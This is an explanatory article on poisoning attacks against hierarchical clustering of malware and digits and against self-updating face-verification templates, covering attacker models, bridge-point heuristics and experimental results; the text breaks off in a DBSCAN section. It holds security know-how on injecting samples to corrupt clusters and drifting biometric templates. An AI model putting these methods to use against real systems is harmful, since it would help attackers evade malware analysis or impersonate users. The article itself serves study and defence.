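# Poisoning attacks on clustering and biometric templates

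## How clustering and face verification learn from data an attacker can supply

A poisoning attack adds crafted samples to the data a machine-learning system learns from, so that it learns the wrong thing. Two kinds of system are unusually open to these attacks because outsiders supply their data in normal use. Antivirus companies sort malicious software (malware) into groups, and they accept many of the files from anyone who sends them. Some face-verification systems update the stored record of a user's face with images taken at login, and anyone can stand in front of the camera.

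Companies group malware automatically because there is so much of it. Kaspersky reports in *The number of the year* that it detected an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7% more than the year before. There may be fewer distinct programs than files. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) explain in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* that malware authors can pack and scramble one program into many variants, but that these variants behave similarly when run. Analysts therefore run each file in a sandbox (a closed, monitored environment), record what it does to the machine or sends over the network, and use a clustering algorithm to group similar records. Each group should correspond to a malware family. Analysts use the groups to write signatures for antivirus software and to spot previously unseen families.

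*Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) names two open routes by which files reach malware clustering systems: honeypots, which are machines that deliberately expose known weaknesses so that malware will infect them, and public scanning services such as VirusTotal. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, any user can submit a file through a web page or a script, and more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services inspect it. VirusTotal shares the results with the partners that examined the file, who use them to improve their products, and may share the file itself with paying customers. VirusTotal says the service was founded on this exchange, in which anyone could send a suspicious file and get a report, and antivirus companies got new samples. According to an undated VirusTotal brochure, the service handles more than two million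 files a day.

People have abused this route at least once. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a case in which researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was 74 to 98 percent similar. The researchers concluded that somebody had run the original file through metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce variants. Some of the variants would not run, but scanners still assigned them to the same family. The record includes no motive and no measure of damage to anyone's clusters, so it is evidence of little more than the bulk submission of manufactured samples.

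In face verification, an outsider supplies data by trying to log in. Face ID, the face unlock on Apple's devices, keeps learning after enrolment. Apple's *Facial matching security* describes how it adds to its stored representation of a face over time to keep up with changes in facial hair or makeup. Touch ID does something similar for fingerprints, and Apple says its sensor continues "to expand the fingerprint map". Face ID uses neural networks and depth images, while the systems in the early poisoning experiments were much simpler, so a result on one does not automatically apply to the other. But in both Face ID and those earlier systems, a login attempt can change the record that the next attempt is compared with.

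### Clustering and the tree of merges

A clustering algorithm groups points without having seen any correct answers. Each point is a feature vector, a list of numbers describing one sample. In a 2013 malware experiment by Biggio and colleagues, each list had six numbers, including how many requests the program made to web servers, the average length of the web addresses and the average amount of data it posted.

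Hierarchical clustering, the kind that the early attacks targeted, starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. The merges form a tree, called a dendrogram, in which the height of each join is the distance between the two clusters when they merged. To get a set of clusters, one cuts the tree at a chosen height, called the cut-off distance, and keeps only the joins below it.

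This depends on how distance is defined between two clusters that hold several points each. Single linkage uses the distance between their closest pair of points, and complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest pair. For example, if five points lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 3, D at 7 and E at 8.5, both rules merge them in the same order but not always at the same heights.

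| Merge | Height under single linkage | Height under complete linkage |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 1 |
| D with E | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C with {A, B} | 2 | 3 |
| {A, B, C} with {D, E} | 4 | 8.5 |

A cut at 2.5 gives the clusters {A, B, C} and {D, E} under single linkage. Complete linkage puts C in its own cluster at the same cut because C is 3 away from A.

Suppose someone adds a sixth point, a bridge point, at 5. It is 2 away from C and 2 away from D, so single linkage joins everything by height 2, and the cut at 2.5 returns one cluster instead of two. Complete linkage groups the new point with C and leaves the rest as before. This does not make complete linkage safe in general, but it shows why single linkage was the natural first target, because one well-placed pair of short gaps can join two clusters, however many points each holds. Security researchers had also used single linkage a good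 deal. Bailey and colleagues, whom Biggio and colleagues credit as the first to cluster malware by program behaviour, used it, and so did Perdisci and colleagues for malware that communicates over the web.

### Face verification and its two thresholds

In face verification, a person claims an identity and the system decides whether the face fits the claim. *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) uses a simple but complete version. The system first masks out the background and scales the face so that size and eye position are always the same. The image is now a long column of pixel values. To shorten it with principal component analysis (PCA), the system subtracts the average face and keeps only the image's coordinates along the few directions in which the training faces vary most. These coordinates are the feature vector, x.

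At enrolment the system takes several images of the user and stores their mean. This mean, or centroid, is the user's template, x_c. At login it computes a similarity score between the new vector and the template,

s(x, x_c) = 1 / (1 + ‖x − x_c‖),

where ‖x − x_c‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. A perfect match scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The system accepts the claim if the score reaches the acceptance threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for instance, it would accept any image within a distance of 0.25 from the template.

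Two rates describe how well this works. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of impostor attempts that the system accepts, and the genuine acceptance rate (GAR) is the share of the real user's attempts that it accepts. A higher threshold lowers both. Biometric Update reported in 2019 that Apple put the chance of a random person unlocking a device at 1 in 1,000,000 with Face ID and 1 in 50,000 with Touch ID, which are in effect claims about FAR. The research systems were far weaker. The 2012 experiment used 40 people photographed by webcam in two sessions about two weeks apart. It set each user's acceptance threshold at 1% FAR, and for several of them the GAR was then below 50%. In attack experiments, FAR usually means the chance that one particular attacker is accepted as the victim. That rate can rise steeply while the rate for other impostors does not change.

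Systems let templates change to avoid a low genuine acceptance rate (GAR). Faces age, and light, pose and expression vary from day to day, so images taken at enrolment gradually stop representing the person. Asking everyone to enrol again is inconvenient, so in self-update the system revises the template automatically, using login images it has accepted with high confidence.

"High confidence" calls for a second threshold, the update threshold, which is usually stricter than the first. Wrongly accepting a stranger lets them in once, but if the system also moves the template towards the stranger's face, the mistake stays and makes the next one more likely. In the numerical example above, an update threshold of 0.9 would let an image change the template only from within a distance of about 0.11. Biggio and colleagues set the update threshold at the point of 0% FAR, where no impostor image in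 their validation set could have triggered an update. As a result, most users' templates were never updated in normal operation.

Apple's Face ID follows different rules. After a successful match, it may keep the new representation if the quality is good enough, but Apple states that it uses this representation for only a finite number of further matches. After a failed match, Face ID can still learn from the face if the match was above a second, lower threshold and the user immediately enters the passcode. The passcode confirms the user's identity when the face match is too weak to do so.

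A strict update threshold keeps out strangers who show the camera their own face. But it only checks how close an image is to the current template, and an attacker who can print a face on paper can control that closeness. If each accepted image shifts the mean a little, a series of such prints can move the template a long way.

### The attacker model

Whether an attack is possible depends on what we assume the attacker wants, knows and can do. In a 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues set out these assumptions for clustering, adapting earlier work on classifiers, which learn from labelled examples.

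An attacker's goal is defined by the kind of harm and its scope. An integrity violation gets something past the system while it otherwise works as usual, an availability violation makes the system's output useless, and a privacy violation extracts information about its users. A targeted attack is aimed at particular samples, while an indiscriminate attack is aimed at any sample. For example, an attacker who wants antivirus analysts to give up on their clusters is attempting an indiscriminate availability violation, and one who wants to log in as a certain colleague is attempting a targeted integrity violation.

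An attacker may have full, partial or no knowledge of each of four things: the data, the features, the clustering algorithm and the algorithm's settings. Perfect knowledge means full knowledge of all four. An attacker without the actual data may still collect a substitute set from the same source, for example by running their own honeypot. If the tool is open source, anyone can see from its code how it computes the features.

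Most of the early experiments assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) defends this assumption as a worst case that bounds how badly a system can do. An evaluation that grants the attacker less depends on the withheld information staying secret. The argument is sound, but the bound does not estimate what a real attacker would achieve, and neither do the experimental figures. The paper also treats a more realistic case for faces, in which the attacker does not know the victim's template but finds a similar enough photograph, for example on a social network.

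The attacker can add at most m samples and cannot change the existing ones. Each added sample must keep its feature values between a lower and an upper bound, for example within the smallest box that contains all the real data, so that the attacker cannot use values no real sample would have. If the added files must remain working malware, the attacker is restricted further, because arbitrary changes to a program can break it. After calculating an ideal feature vector, the attacker must still build an actual file or print an actual face that has it.

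Put together, these assumptions make the attack an optimisation problem:

maximise E_{θ∼μ}[ g(A′; θ) ] over all A′ in Ω(A).

A is the attacker's initial set of samples, which may be empty. Ω(A) is the collection of all sample sets the attacker can produce from A, and A′ is the one chosen. θ is a full description of the system (data, features, algorithm, settings), and μ is a probability distribution representing the attacker's uncertainty about θ. The function g scores how well A′ serves the attacker's goal if θ is correct, and E averages this score over μ. If the attacker has perfect knowledge, only one θ is possible and no average is needed. No formula solves the problem for hierarchical clustering, because the only way to find out how the clusters will respond to a new point is to run the algorithm. Attackers therefore need rules of thumb, the first of which was to search for good bridge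 points.

### Measuring the damage

For an attack on availability, g should measure how much the clusters have changed. Biggio and colleagues use the clustering distance

d_c(Y, Y′) = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖_F.

Y is a table with one row per sample and one column per cluster. An entry is 1 if the sample belongs to the cluster and 0 otherwise. Multiplying Y by its transpose gives a square table with one row and one column per sample, where an entry is 1 if the two samples share a cluster. Y′ is the version of Y after the attack. The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

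Three points are enough to see it work. Before the attack, points 1 and 2 are together and 3 is alone. Afterwards 1 is alone, and 2 and 3 are together. The two square tables are

| YYᵀ (before) | Y′Y′ᵀ (after) |
|---|---|
| 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 0 1 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 |

They differ in four places: row 1 column 2, row 2 column 3, and the mirror images of these two. Each difference squares to 1, so the squares sum to 4, and d_c is 2. The names and order of the clusters don't affect d_c, because the square tables record only which points share a cluster.

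d_c is the square root of the number of pairs that one clustering groups together and the other does not, with each pair counted twice, once in each order. The 2013 paper describes it as the count itself. Merging a cluster of a points with one of b points changes ab pairs, so d_c is √(2ab). This is about 71 for two clusters of 50, whereas splitting a single point from a cluster of 50 gives about 10. An attacker who maximises d_c will therefore target large clusters.

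The algorithm clusters all the points, but the injected ones are deleted from the result before d_c is computed, so the comparison covers only the original samples. Biggio and colleagues explain in the 2014 paper that the attacker wants to spoil the grouping of the real data, and that counting the injected samples could bias the measurement. In the five-point example under single linkage, the bridge point at 5 merges a cluster of three with a cluster of two, which changes six pairs and gives a d_c of √12, or about 3.5. If the attacker thought cut-offs of 2.5 and 1.8 equally likely, the expected d_c would be half that, since at 1.8 the point at 5 joins nothing.

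A large d_c means only that the clustering differs greatly from the one before the attack, which may itself have matched the true malware families poorly.

### Poisoning, obfuscation and other things that go wrong

The same framework yields a second attack on clustering, obfuscation, in which the attacker alters their own samples so that they join a chosen existing cluster while the other clusters stay the same. Suppose the attacker's malware sits at 14 on the line of five points. Under single linkage with a cut at 2.5, it forms a cluster by itself, where an analyst may well notice it. If the attacker moves it to 10.5, it is 2 away from E and joins {D, E}, and the original points stay grouped as before. The attacker minimises the distance to a clustering of their own design, subject to a limit on how far a sample may move, 3.5 in this case. A poisoner instead maximises the distance from the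 old clustering, subject to a limit on the number of samples. In the terms of the attacker model, poisoning a clustering is an indiscriminate attack on availability, and obfuscation is a targeted attack on integrity.

Poisoning attacks on clustering and face verification interfere with the learning itself, and Roli and colleagues call such attacks causative. They call attacks that leave the trained model unchanged exploratory, as when a spammer misspells a word to slip past a filter. Clustering has no separate test phase, so an attacker can change its output only through the data being grouped. Face verification has separate training and test phases, and an attacker can use a printed photograph in either. An attacker who uses the photograph as a mask has to hold it up each time, but one who uses it to poison the template can change the template until the system accepts their bare face.

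Statisticians who study clustering stability measure how much the clusters change when the data vary by chance. A stable clustering offers some security against random disturbances, but Biggio and colleagues point out that an attacker's samples are designed to exploit the algorithm. In the example of five points on a line, an extra point merges the two single-linkage clusters only if it falls between 4.5 and 5.5. A point placed at random between 0 and 8.5 does so about 12% of the time, whereas an attacker who knows the data succeeds on the first attempt. With hundreds of features instead of one, random points succeed even less often, but the attacker can still compute where to place the point.

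The idea of attacking a clustering in this way came from work on surveillance at Queen's University in Canada. In his 2007 master's thesis, *Counter-Surveillance in an Algorithmic World*, Dutrisac argued that people resisting surveillance had learned to disrupt the collection of data and the response to it, but had neglected the analysis in between. He developed ways to subvert classification, cluster analysis and association rules. In a short paper, *Hiding clusters in adversarial settings*, Dutrisac and Skillicorn (2008) reasoned that people with something to hide produce unusual records because of what they do, but not too unusual, because they try to look normal. Their records should therefore form small clusters at the fringe of normal ones, where many standard algorithms fail to pick them out. They also reported that a few carefully chosen records were enough to subvert more sophisticated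 algorithms. In their 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues credit them with both basic techniques, hiding points at the edge of a cluster and placing points between two clusters to join them. Biggio and colleagues found that a systematic way to evaluate such attacks was missing, and they tried out their own method of evaluation on single linkage.

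## Attacks on single-linkage clustering with a few bridge points

An attacker cannot run the clustering algorithm for every possible bridge point position because there are far too many. In their 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues considered simulated annealing, a random search in which the attacker moves the attack points, re-clusters after each move and keeps the most damaging set. This would take a very large number of clustering runs, so they looked for a faster method.

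The 2013 paper computed the clustering distance d_c for different positions of one extra point added to 100 points in a plane. The distance was highest when the extra point lay between two clusters that were already close together, because it joined them into one. The paper extended the work of Dutrisac and Skillicorn with a fast way to find such positions.

### Reading the bridges off the tree

In single linkage, every merge in the tree comes from one pair of points, the closest pair between the two clusters. Each merge reduces the number of clusters by one, so a cut that leaves k clusters has undone exactly k − 1 merges. The k − 1 pairs behind those merges mark the narrowest gaps, and the attacker can read them directly from the tree. The attack then runs as follows:

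1. Cluster the current data and list the k − 1 pairs whose links the cut has removed.
2. Take the midpoint of each pair as a candidate.
3. Choose one candidate and add it to the data.
4. Repeat until all m attack points are in place.

This is a greedy search. At each step the attacker takes the candidate that looks best, and never moves or removes a point afterwards.

The attack exploits a weakness that statisticians call chaining. *A density-sensitive hierarchical clustering method* (2012) explains that single linkage automatically merges any two clusters connected by a chain of points, and that practitioners usually prefer average or complete linkage for this reason. The same paper counts stability among the main advantages of single linkage, but this stability concerns small perturbations. If every point moves by at most ε, no merge height changes by more than 2ε. A bridge point appears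 in the middle of an empty gap, far from any existing point, so this stability gives little protection against it.

### The cut rule and the form of the damage

Suppose six points lie on a line and form the clusters {0, 1, 3} and {6, 7, 8} at a cut-off distance of 2.5. The cut has removed one link, between 3 and 6, so the only candidate for a bridge point is its midpoint, 4.5. Adding this point replaces the gap of 3 with two gaps of 1.5. The result depends on where the defender cuts the new tree.

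| Cut-off | Clusters of the original points | Pairs changed | d_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Six single points | 6 | √12 ≈ 3.5 |
| Between 1 and 1.5 | {0, 1}, {3}, {6, 7, 8} | 2 | 2 |
| Between 1.5 and 2 | {0, 1}, {3, 6, 7, 8} | 5 | √10 ≈ 3.2 |
| Above 2 | {0, 1, 3, 6, 7, 8} | 9 | √18 ≈ 4.2 |

If the defender keeps the old cut-off of 2.5, the bridge point merges the clusters into one, and d_c is √18. If the defender can choose the least harmful cut-off, they choose one below 1.5, which isolates the bridge point but also breaks the link of length 2 between 1 and 3. The first cluster then loses a member, and d_c is 2.

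Biggio and colleagues used the second rule. After each injected point, their clustering algorithm picks the cut that gives the smallest d_c from the clustering of the clean data. No real defender could do this, because it requires knowing the clean clustering, and a defender who knew that would not need to cluster the data again. Biggio and colleagues concede that the rule may be unrealistic, and use it to find the least damage the attack could do to the algorithm.

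The rule strongly favours splitting clusters over merging them. Merging two clusters of 330 points each changes 330 × 330 = 108,900 pairs, while breaking both into single points changes slightly fewer, 330 × 329 = 108,570. A defender who minimises d_c would therefore split two equal clusters into single points rather than let them merge.

In this example, a single bridge point does damage under the lenient rule only because half the gap (1.5) is shorter than the longest link inside a cluster (2). If the first cluster were {1, 2, 3}, a cut at 1.2 would isolate the bridge point and leave both clusters intact, and the attacker would need more points to fill the gap. Attacking compact clusters that are far apart therefore takes more bridge points, although a fixed cut-off loses some of this advantage.

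### Three ways of choosing a candidate

The attacker still has to pick one of the k − 1 midpoints. Biggio and colleagues tried three methods.

Bridge (Best) adds each candidate in turn, re-runs the clustering and keeps the one that gives the highest d_c. This takes k − 1 runs for every injected point.

Bridge (Hard) avoids these runs by assuming that a candidate will merge the two clusters on either side of it. It gives the points of one cluster the other's label and computes d_c from the new labels. In practice this favours links between large clusters, even if one point cannot bridge them.

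Bridge (Best) and Bridge (Hard) choose different points if the example gains a third cluster, with ten points at 14, 15 and so on up to 23, and the cut-off stays at 2.5. The candidates are now 4.5 and 11. Bridge (Best) computes a d_c of √18 for 4.5, which merges the two small clusters. A point at 11 merges nothing, because it leaves two gaps of 3, so Bridge (Best) chooses 4.5. Bridge (Hard) treats 11 as merging {6, 7, 8} with the cluster of ten, which would change 30 pairs, so it chooses 11.

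That choice helps only if the attacker completes the bridge with two more points, at 9.5 and 12.5. But Bridge (Hard) now predicts no gain from either point, because each would only join a cluster to the lone attack point at 11, which doesn't change whether any two original samples share a cluster. Bridge (Hard) therefore places its next point at 4.5 and leaves the larger bridge unfinished.

Bridge (Soft) deals with this by giving every point a degree of membership in every cluster. The membership of a point x in a cluster c is

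w_c K_c(x) / Σ_b w_b K_b(x),

where w_c is the cluster's share of all the points. The sum runs over all clusters b, so the memberships of x add up to 1. K_c(x) is a Gaussian kernel estimate, which measures how close x is to the members of the cluster:

K_c(x) = (1 / |c|) Σ exp(−‖x − y‖² / h), summed over the members y of c.

The bandwidth h sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. In the two-cluster example, the average distance between points is about 4. With h = 4, the point at 3 belongs 92% to {0, 1, 3} and 8% to {6, 7, 8}, while the point at 0 belongs almost entirely to {0, 1, 3}.

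These graded memberships can show progress on an unfinished bridge. In the example with three clusters, the point at 14 has a membership of less than 0.01% in {6, 7, 8}, but this rises to about 4% if the attack point at 11 counts as part of that cluster. The estimated d_c therefore changes before any clusters merge, which gives the attacker a reason to continue.

Biggio and colleagues set h near the average distance between samples, to avoid two extremes. With a very small h, every point belongs wholly to its own cluster and the method reduces to Bridge (Hard). With a very large h, all points have the same memberships. (The paper states these two limits the other way round, which does not fit its own formula.)

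### Experiments on shapes, malware and digits

Biggio and colleagues compared the three methods with two random baselines. Random places each attack point at a random position in the smallest box that contains the data. Random (Best) draws k − 1 such points, tests each by re-clustering and keeps the most damaging one, so it tests as many candidates as Bridge (Best).

Besides d_c, they reported two scores that show the kind of damage the attack does. Split is the number of final clusters that an initial cluster is spread over, and Merge is the number of initial clusters that a final cluster's members come from. In the example with two clusters, the fixed cut-off gives a Split of 1 and a Merge of 2, and the lenient rule gives an average Split of 1.5 and a Merge of 1. The paper's formulas take the largest value over all clusters, but its results must be averages. It reports a Merge score of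 1.02 for one experiment, and because the largest values are whole numbers, the mean of five of them cannot be 1.02.

The first experiment used the artificial banana-shaped dataset from PRTools, a pattern-recognition toolbox. Each run drew 80 two-dimensional points in four clusters, and the attacker added up to 20 more, or 20% of the total. After each addition, the clustering algorithm could split the data into 2 to 50 clusters. By the end it produced about 7 to 14, depending on the attack method.

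The second experiment used malware that communicates over the web, described by the six traffic features introduced earlier. For each run, the researchers drew 475 samples from a set of 1,000 that Perdisci and colleagues had collected in March 2010. They chose the initial clusters with the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread within clusters with the distance between them, and got about nine. The attacker could add up to 25 samples, or 5% of the total, and the algorithm could again choose up to 50 clusters.

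For the third, they used images of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6 from the MNIST collection, with 784 pixels each. To make sure each digit formed its own cluster, they kept only the 700 images closest to that digit's average, and drew 330 of these per digit for each run. The attacker could add 10 images to these 990, or 1% of the total. The algorithm could choose up to 100 clusters.

The table gives Split and Merge at the end of each attack, averaged over five runs.

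| Method | Banana shapes, 20% added | Malware, 5% added | Digits, 1% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 / 1.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Random (Best) | 1.40 / 1.54 | 1.00 / 1.34 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Bridge (Best) | 2.40 / 1.40 | 1.49 / 1.31 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Soft) | 3.85 / 1.22 | 2.76 / 1.12 | 33.9 / 1.02 |
| Bridge (Hard) | 3.75 / 1.21 | 2.41 / 1.10 | 34.0 / 1.02 |

On the banana shapes, all three bridge methods reached a similar d_c and clearly beat the random methods, although even random points did noticeable harm. Bridge (Best) produced fewer and more mixed clusters, while the other two bridge methods mainly split clusters.

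On the malware, Bridge (Soft) gradually pulled ahead in d_c as the share of injected samples approached 5%. Biggio and colleagues explain that it tends to work on clusters too far apart for a single point to join, which Bridge (Best) ignores and Bridge (Hard) does not always choose. The method that tests every candidate against the real algorithm therefore lost to one that relies on an estimate, because the best next point need not belong to the best set of 25. The ranking of Soft over Hard is less certain. Their Split scores on the malware have standard deviations of 0.84 and 0.73 over only five runs, and each of these is more than twice the difference between the scores. With Soft and Hard, the clustering ended with about 20 to 25 clusters. (One sentence in the paper gives three initial clusters for this experiment, but only nine or so would fit that total and a Split of 2.4 to 2.8.)

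The malware experiment also simplified the system that Perdisci and colleagues had published. It used only the first of two clustering stages and replaced the original algorithm, BIRCH, with single linkage. Perdisci and colleagues had found that this replacement made little difference to cluster quality. Nobody tested how the second stage would have affected the damaged clusters.

The attack had its largest effect on the digits. When the attacker controlled only 0.2% of the data, or two images, the number of clusters jumped to the maximum of 100. Split reached 34, which is about as high as it could go with three digits and a limit of 100 clusters. Merge stayed at 1.02, so almost every cluster contained only one kind of digit.

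A Split of 34 may also overstate the damage, because the score ignores the size of the fragments. A cluster of 330 images has a Split of 34 if 33 images each end up in a cluster of their own, and also if it breaks into 34 pieces of about ten. The first outcome separates about 10,300 pairs of images, and an analyst could probably still use the cluster that remains. The second separates about 52,800 pairs.

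### Why random points fail and bridge points succeed

A random point is less likely to land where it can join two clusters when the data has more features. Suppose the region where it can do so covers a tenth of the data's range in every feature. A random point lands there one time in ten with one feature and one time in a million with six. With 784 features there is effectively no chance, and a random image is noise that resembles no digit. But the midpoint of two samples is half as far from each as they are from one another, regardless of the number of features. The first attack images for the digits looked like blends of a 0 and a 6, or of a 1 and a 6.

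Biggio and colleagues conclude that having many features protects a clustering from random points but makes it drastically more vulnerable to well-designed ones. The first claim is convincing. The evidence for the second is a comparison of the digits with two data sets that also differ from them in the number of clusters, the shape of the data and the number of clusters the algorithm may choose. A plausible explanation for the second claim is that, with many features, an image's nearest neighbour in its own class can be almost as far away as the nearest image of another class. Half the gap between classes is then shorter than many of the links within them, so a defender who cuts low enough to isolate the bridge also breaks those links. An experiment that varied only the number of features would settle the question, but the paper does not include one.

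The failure of random points also depends on the cut rule. In the malware and digit experiments, the clustering algorithm put each random point in its own cluster and always had enough clusters to do so. The malware experiment started with 9 clusters and injected 25 samples, so at most 34 of the 50 allowed clusters were needed.

A defender who fixes the number of clusters in advance loses this escape. Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013) proved in *Clustering Oligarchies* that k − 1 added points can then be enough to ruin a clustering with k well-separated clusters, however many points it contains. The added points only have to be far from the data and from each other. A linkage algorithm set to return k clusters gives each outlier its own cluster and puts all the original data into the one that remains. In the example with two clusters, a single point at 20 would do this, and the attacker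 would need to know almost nothing about the data. The box constraint in the 2013 experiments rules out a point at 20, since the data end at 8. But a box with hundreds of features has plenty of empty space far from any sample, so the constraint protects less there.

In *Average Sensitivity of Hierarchical k-Median Clustering*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) later measured how much a clustering changes on average when one random point is deleted. They proved that for single linkage the change can be proportional to the size of the whole data set. For example, if the points are evenly spaced on a line, deleting any interior point opens the widest gap. Single linkage will split the data there when asked for two clusters, so the result depends entirely on which point is missing.

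Few real data sets look like this. Li and colleagues found that single linkage was quite stable on the real data they tested, and they proved that it has low sensitivity when the clusters are strong. But their measure of sensitivity is an average over randomly chosen points, so a data set can have low average sensitivity and still contain a gap that one well-placed new point would close.

### Moving 3s towards 6s

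Biggio and colleagues tested the obfuscation attack only on digits. They kept the three clusters of 330 images and added the attacker's cluster, 100 images of the digit 3. The attacker wanted the 3s to join the cluster of 6s without changing the clusters of 0s and 1s.

For each of the 3s, a, the attacker finds the closest 6, d, and moves the image along the straight line towards it:

a′ = a + α(d − a), where α = min(1, d_max / ‖d − a‖).

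The limit d_max is the largest change allowed to any image. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning 16 pixels from black to white changes an image by 4. If the nearest 6 is within the limit, the altered image becomes an exact copy of that 6.

The cut rule is again unrealistically helpful to the defender. The algorithm picks the cut whose result is closest to the four clusters it would have produced from the unaltered 3s.

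As the limit d_max grew, the 3s first broke into two or three smaller clusters, because the algorithm could keep some of them away from the 6s only by splitting them from the other 3s. At a limit of about 3 to 4, the attack succeeded almost perfectly, and the algorithm returned three clusters, with the 3s and 6s together. Beyond 4, the attack became less successful, and some of the attacker's images again formed their own cluster.

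A stronger attack works less well here, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to bridging. At a limit of 3 or 4, some of the altered images lie between the two groups and link the remaining 3s to the 6s. With a higher limit, these images move into the cluster of 6s. The remaining 3s lose their link to that cluster, and the algorithm can separate them from it again.

The attacker therefore does best by stopping partway, which also makes the altered images harder to notice. At limits between 2 and 4, the example image in the paper still clearly resembles a 3. Biggio and colleagues suggest that a cleverer attacker could alter only a few images to serve as bridges, but they did not test this.

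### What the measured damage depends on

The lenient cut rule means the experiments may understate the damage, because for a given set of attack points, every other cut within the permitted range gives a d_c at least as high. A defender who only cut the tree, choosing the new cut with the Davies–Bouldin index, for instance, could do no better than the experiments show and might do worse. This does not hold for Split and Merge separately. Another cut might well give far fewer than 34 fragments per digit while mixing the digits together.

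The experiments also understate the possible damage because the attacker's search is greedy. The attacker considers only midpoints, adds them one at a time and never revises a choice. Bridge (Soft) overtook Bridge (Best) on the malware, so always taking the largest immediate gain does not produce the best attack. Biggio and colleagues call their analysis an upper bound on the damage, against which later researchers could compare attackers who know less. That is too strong, because either a better search or a worse cut could do more damage than they measured.

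The experiments also make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice, because the attacker knows every sample in the data. A real attacker would at best have a similar collection. How much this matters depends on how precisely the bridge point must be placed. In the example with two clusters and a fixed cut-off of 2.5, any point between 3.5 and 5.5 joins the clusters, so the attacker can miss the midpoint by up to 1. If the gap were 4.8 instead of 3, the margin would be only 0.1. The 2013 paper left attacks with limited knowledge to future work.

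Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, criticised earlier attacks on clustering for assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge. Their attacker does not know the algorithm or its settings and can only submit data and look at the resulting clusters. But this attacker alters existing samples instead of adding new ones, and still has the full table of feature values, which is probably the hardest part of perfect knowledge for an outsider to obtain.

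An attacker must also turn the chosen feature values into a real sample. Biggio and colleagues did not consider this a serious problem in their experiments, because changes to the features corresponded directly to changes in the sample. The features of a digit image are its pixel values, and a program can send a chosen number of web requests of a chosen length. The researchers acknowledged that the step could be much harder with more complicated features. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014) faced this problem when they extended the bridge attack to Malheur, an open-source tool that clusters malware by its behaviour.

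The 2013 experiments tested only single linkage, so they support a narrower claim than that of Guralnik, Moran and colleagues (2017), who treated the results as evidence of a major vulnerability in hierarchical clustering generally. Biggio and colleagues thought algorithms based on averages or density might resist poisoning better, and warned against generalising without further tests. Biggio and Roli (2014) carried out the first of these a year later in *Poisoning complete-linkage hierarchical clustering*, designing a separate attack for complete linkage.

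## Attacks on complete-linkage, density-based and centre-based clustering

Single linkage is easy to attack because one short gap is enough to join two clusters. Other algorithms use more of the data when they form clusters, and Biggio and colleagues suspected in 2013 that those based on averages or density would be harder to poison. In later work on complete linkage, DBSCAN and k-means, density gave little protection, but averaging limited the damage as long as the attacker's points had to stay near the data.

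### Complete linkage

Under complete linkage, a bridge point no longer joins two clusters, because it cannot bring their farthest points closer together. If the defender cuts the tree at a fixed height, two samples farther apart than that height cannot share a cluster, however many points the attacker adds.

The attacker can still split a cluster. Take the clusters {0, 1, 3} and {7, 7.4, 8} on a line, which complete linkage finds at any cut-off between 3 and 8. The attacker adds a point at 5.2. The sample at 3 merges with it at height 2.2, before it can merge with {0, 1} at height 3. The new pair {3, 5.2} is 5 away from {7, 7.4, 8} and 5.2 away from {0, 1}, so it merges with {7, 7.4, 8}, separating 3 from its original cluster.

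| Cut-off | Clusters of the original points | Pairs changed | d_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 5 | {0, 1}, {3}, {7, 7.4, 8} | 2 | 2 |
| Between 5 and 8 | {0, 1}, {3, 7, 7.4, 8} | 5 | √10 ≈ 3.2 |
| Above 8 | {0, 1, 3, 7, 7.4, 8} | 9 | √18 ≈ 4.2 |

A cut below 1 breaks up both clusters, so no cut recovers the original ones. Which algorithm is safer depends on how the defender cuts the tree. If the defender can choose the least harmful cut, as in the 2013 experiments, single linkage does better here because a cut at 2.1 leaves both clusters intact. But if the defender keeps a fixed cut-off, single linkage merges everything at 2.5, while complete linkage at 3.5 loses only the sample at 3.

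In *Poisoning complete-linkage hierarchical clustering*, Biggio, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2014) designed an attack for complete linkage. They reported that it was effective on artificial data, malware and handwritten digits, the same kinds of data on which single linkage had failed a year earlier.

### DBSCAN and the price of a chain

DBSCAN, a popular density-based algorithm, has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A sample is a core point if at least the minimum number of samples, counting itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of one another belong to the same cluster, and each cluster also includes the other samples within the radius of its core points. Samples that belong to no cluster are treated as noise. In *Faster DBSCAN via subsampled similarity queries*, Jiang, Jang and Łacki describe the same rule using a graph that links all samples within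 the radius of each other. The connected groups of core points in this graph determine the clusters.

With a minimum of two, any sample with a neighbour is a core point, and DBSCAN gives the same clusters as single linkage cut at the radius. A higher minimum makes chains harder to build, because a lone point in a gap has few neighbours, but still possible. For example, with a radius of 2.5 and a minimum of three, DBSCAN finds the clusters {0, 1, 3} and {7, 7.4, 8}. An added point at 5.2 has the samples at 3, 7 and 7.4 within its radius. The added point and the sample at 3 both become core points, which merges the two clusters.

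Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015), in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, carried out this kind of attack on AnDarwin, a tool that looks for plagiarised Android apps. Plagiarists copy apps to collect the advertising revenue. AnDarwin had gathered 265,000 apps from 17 app markets and used DBSCAN to cluster near-identical ones. If a cluster contains apps by more than one developer, at least one of them has probably copied.

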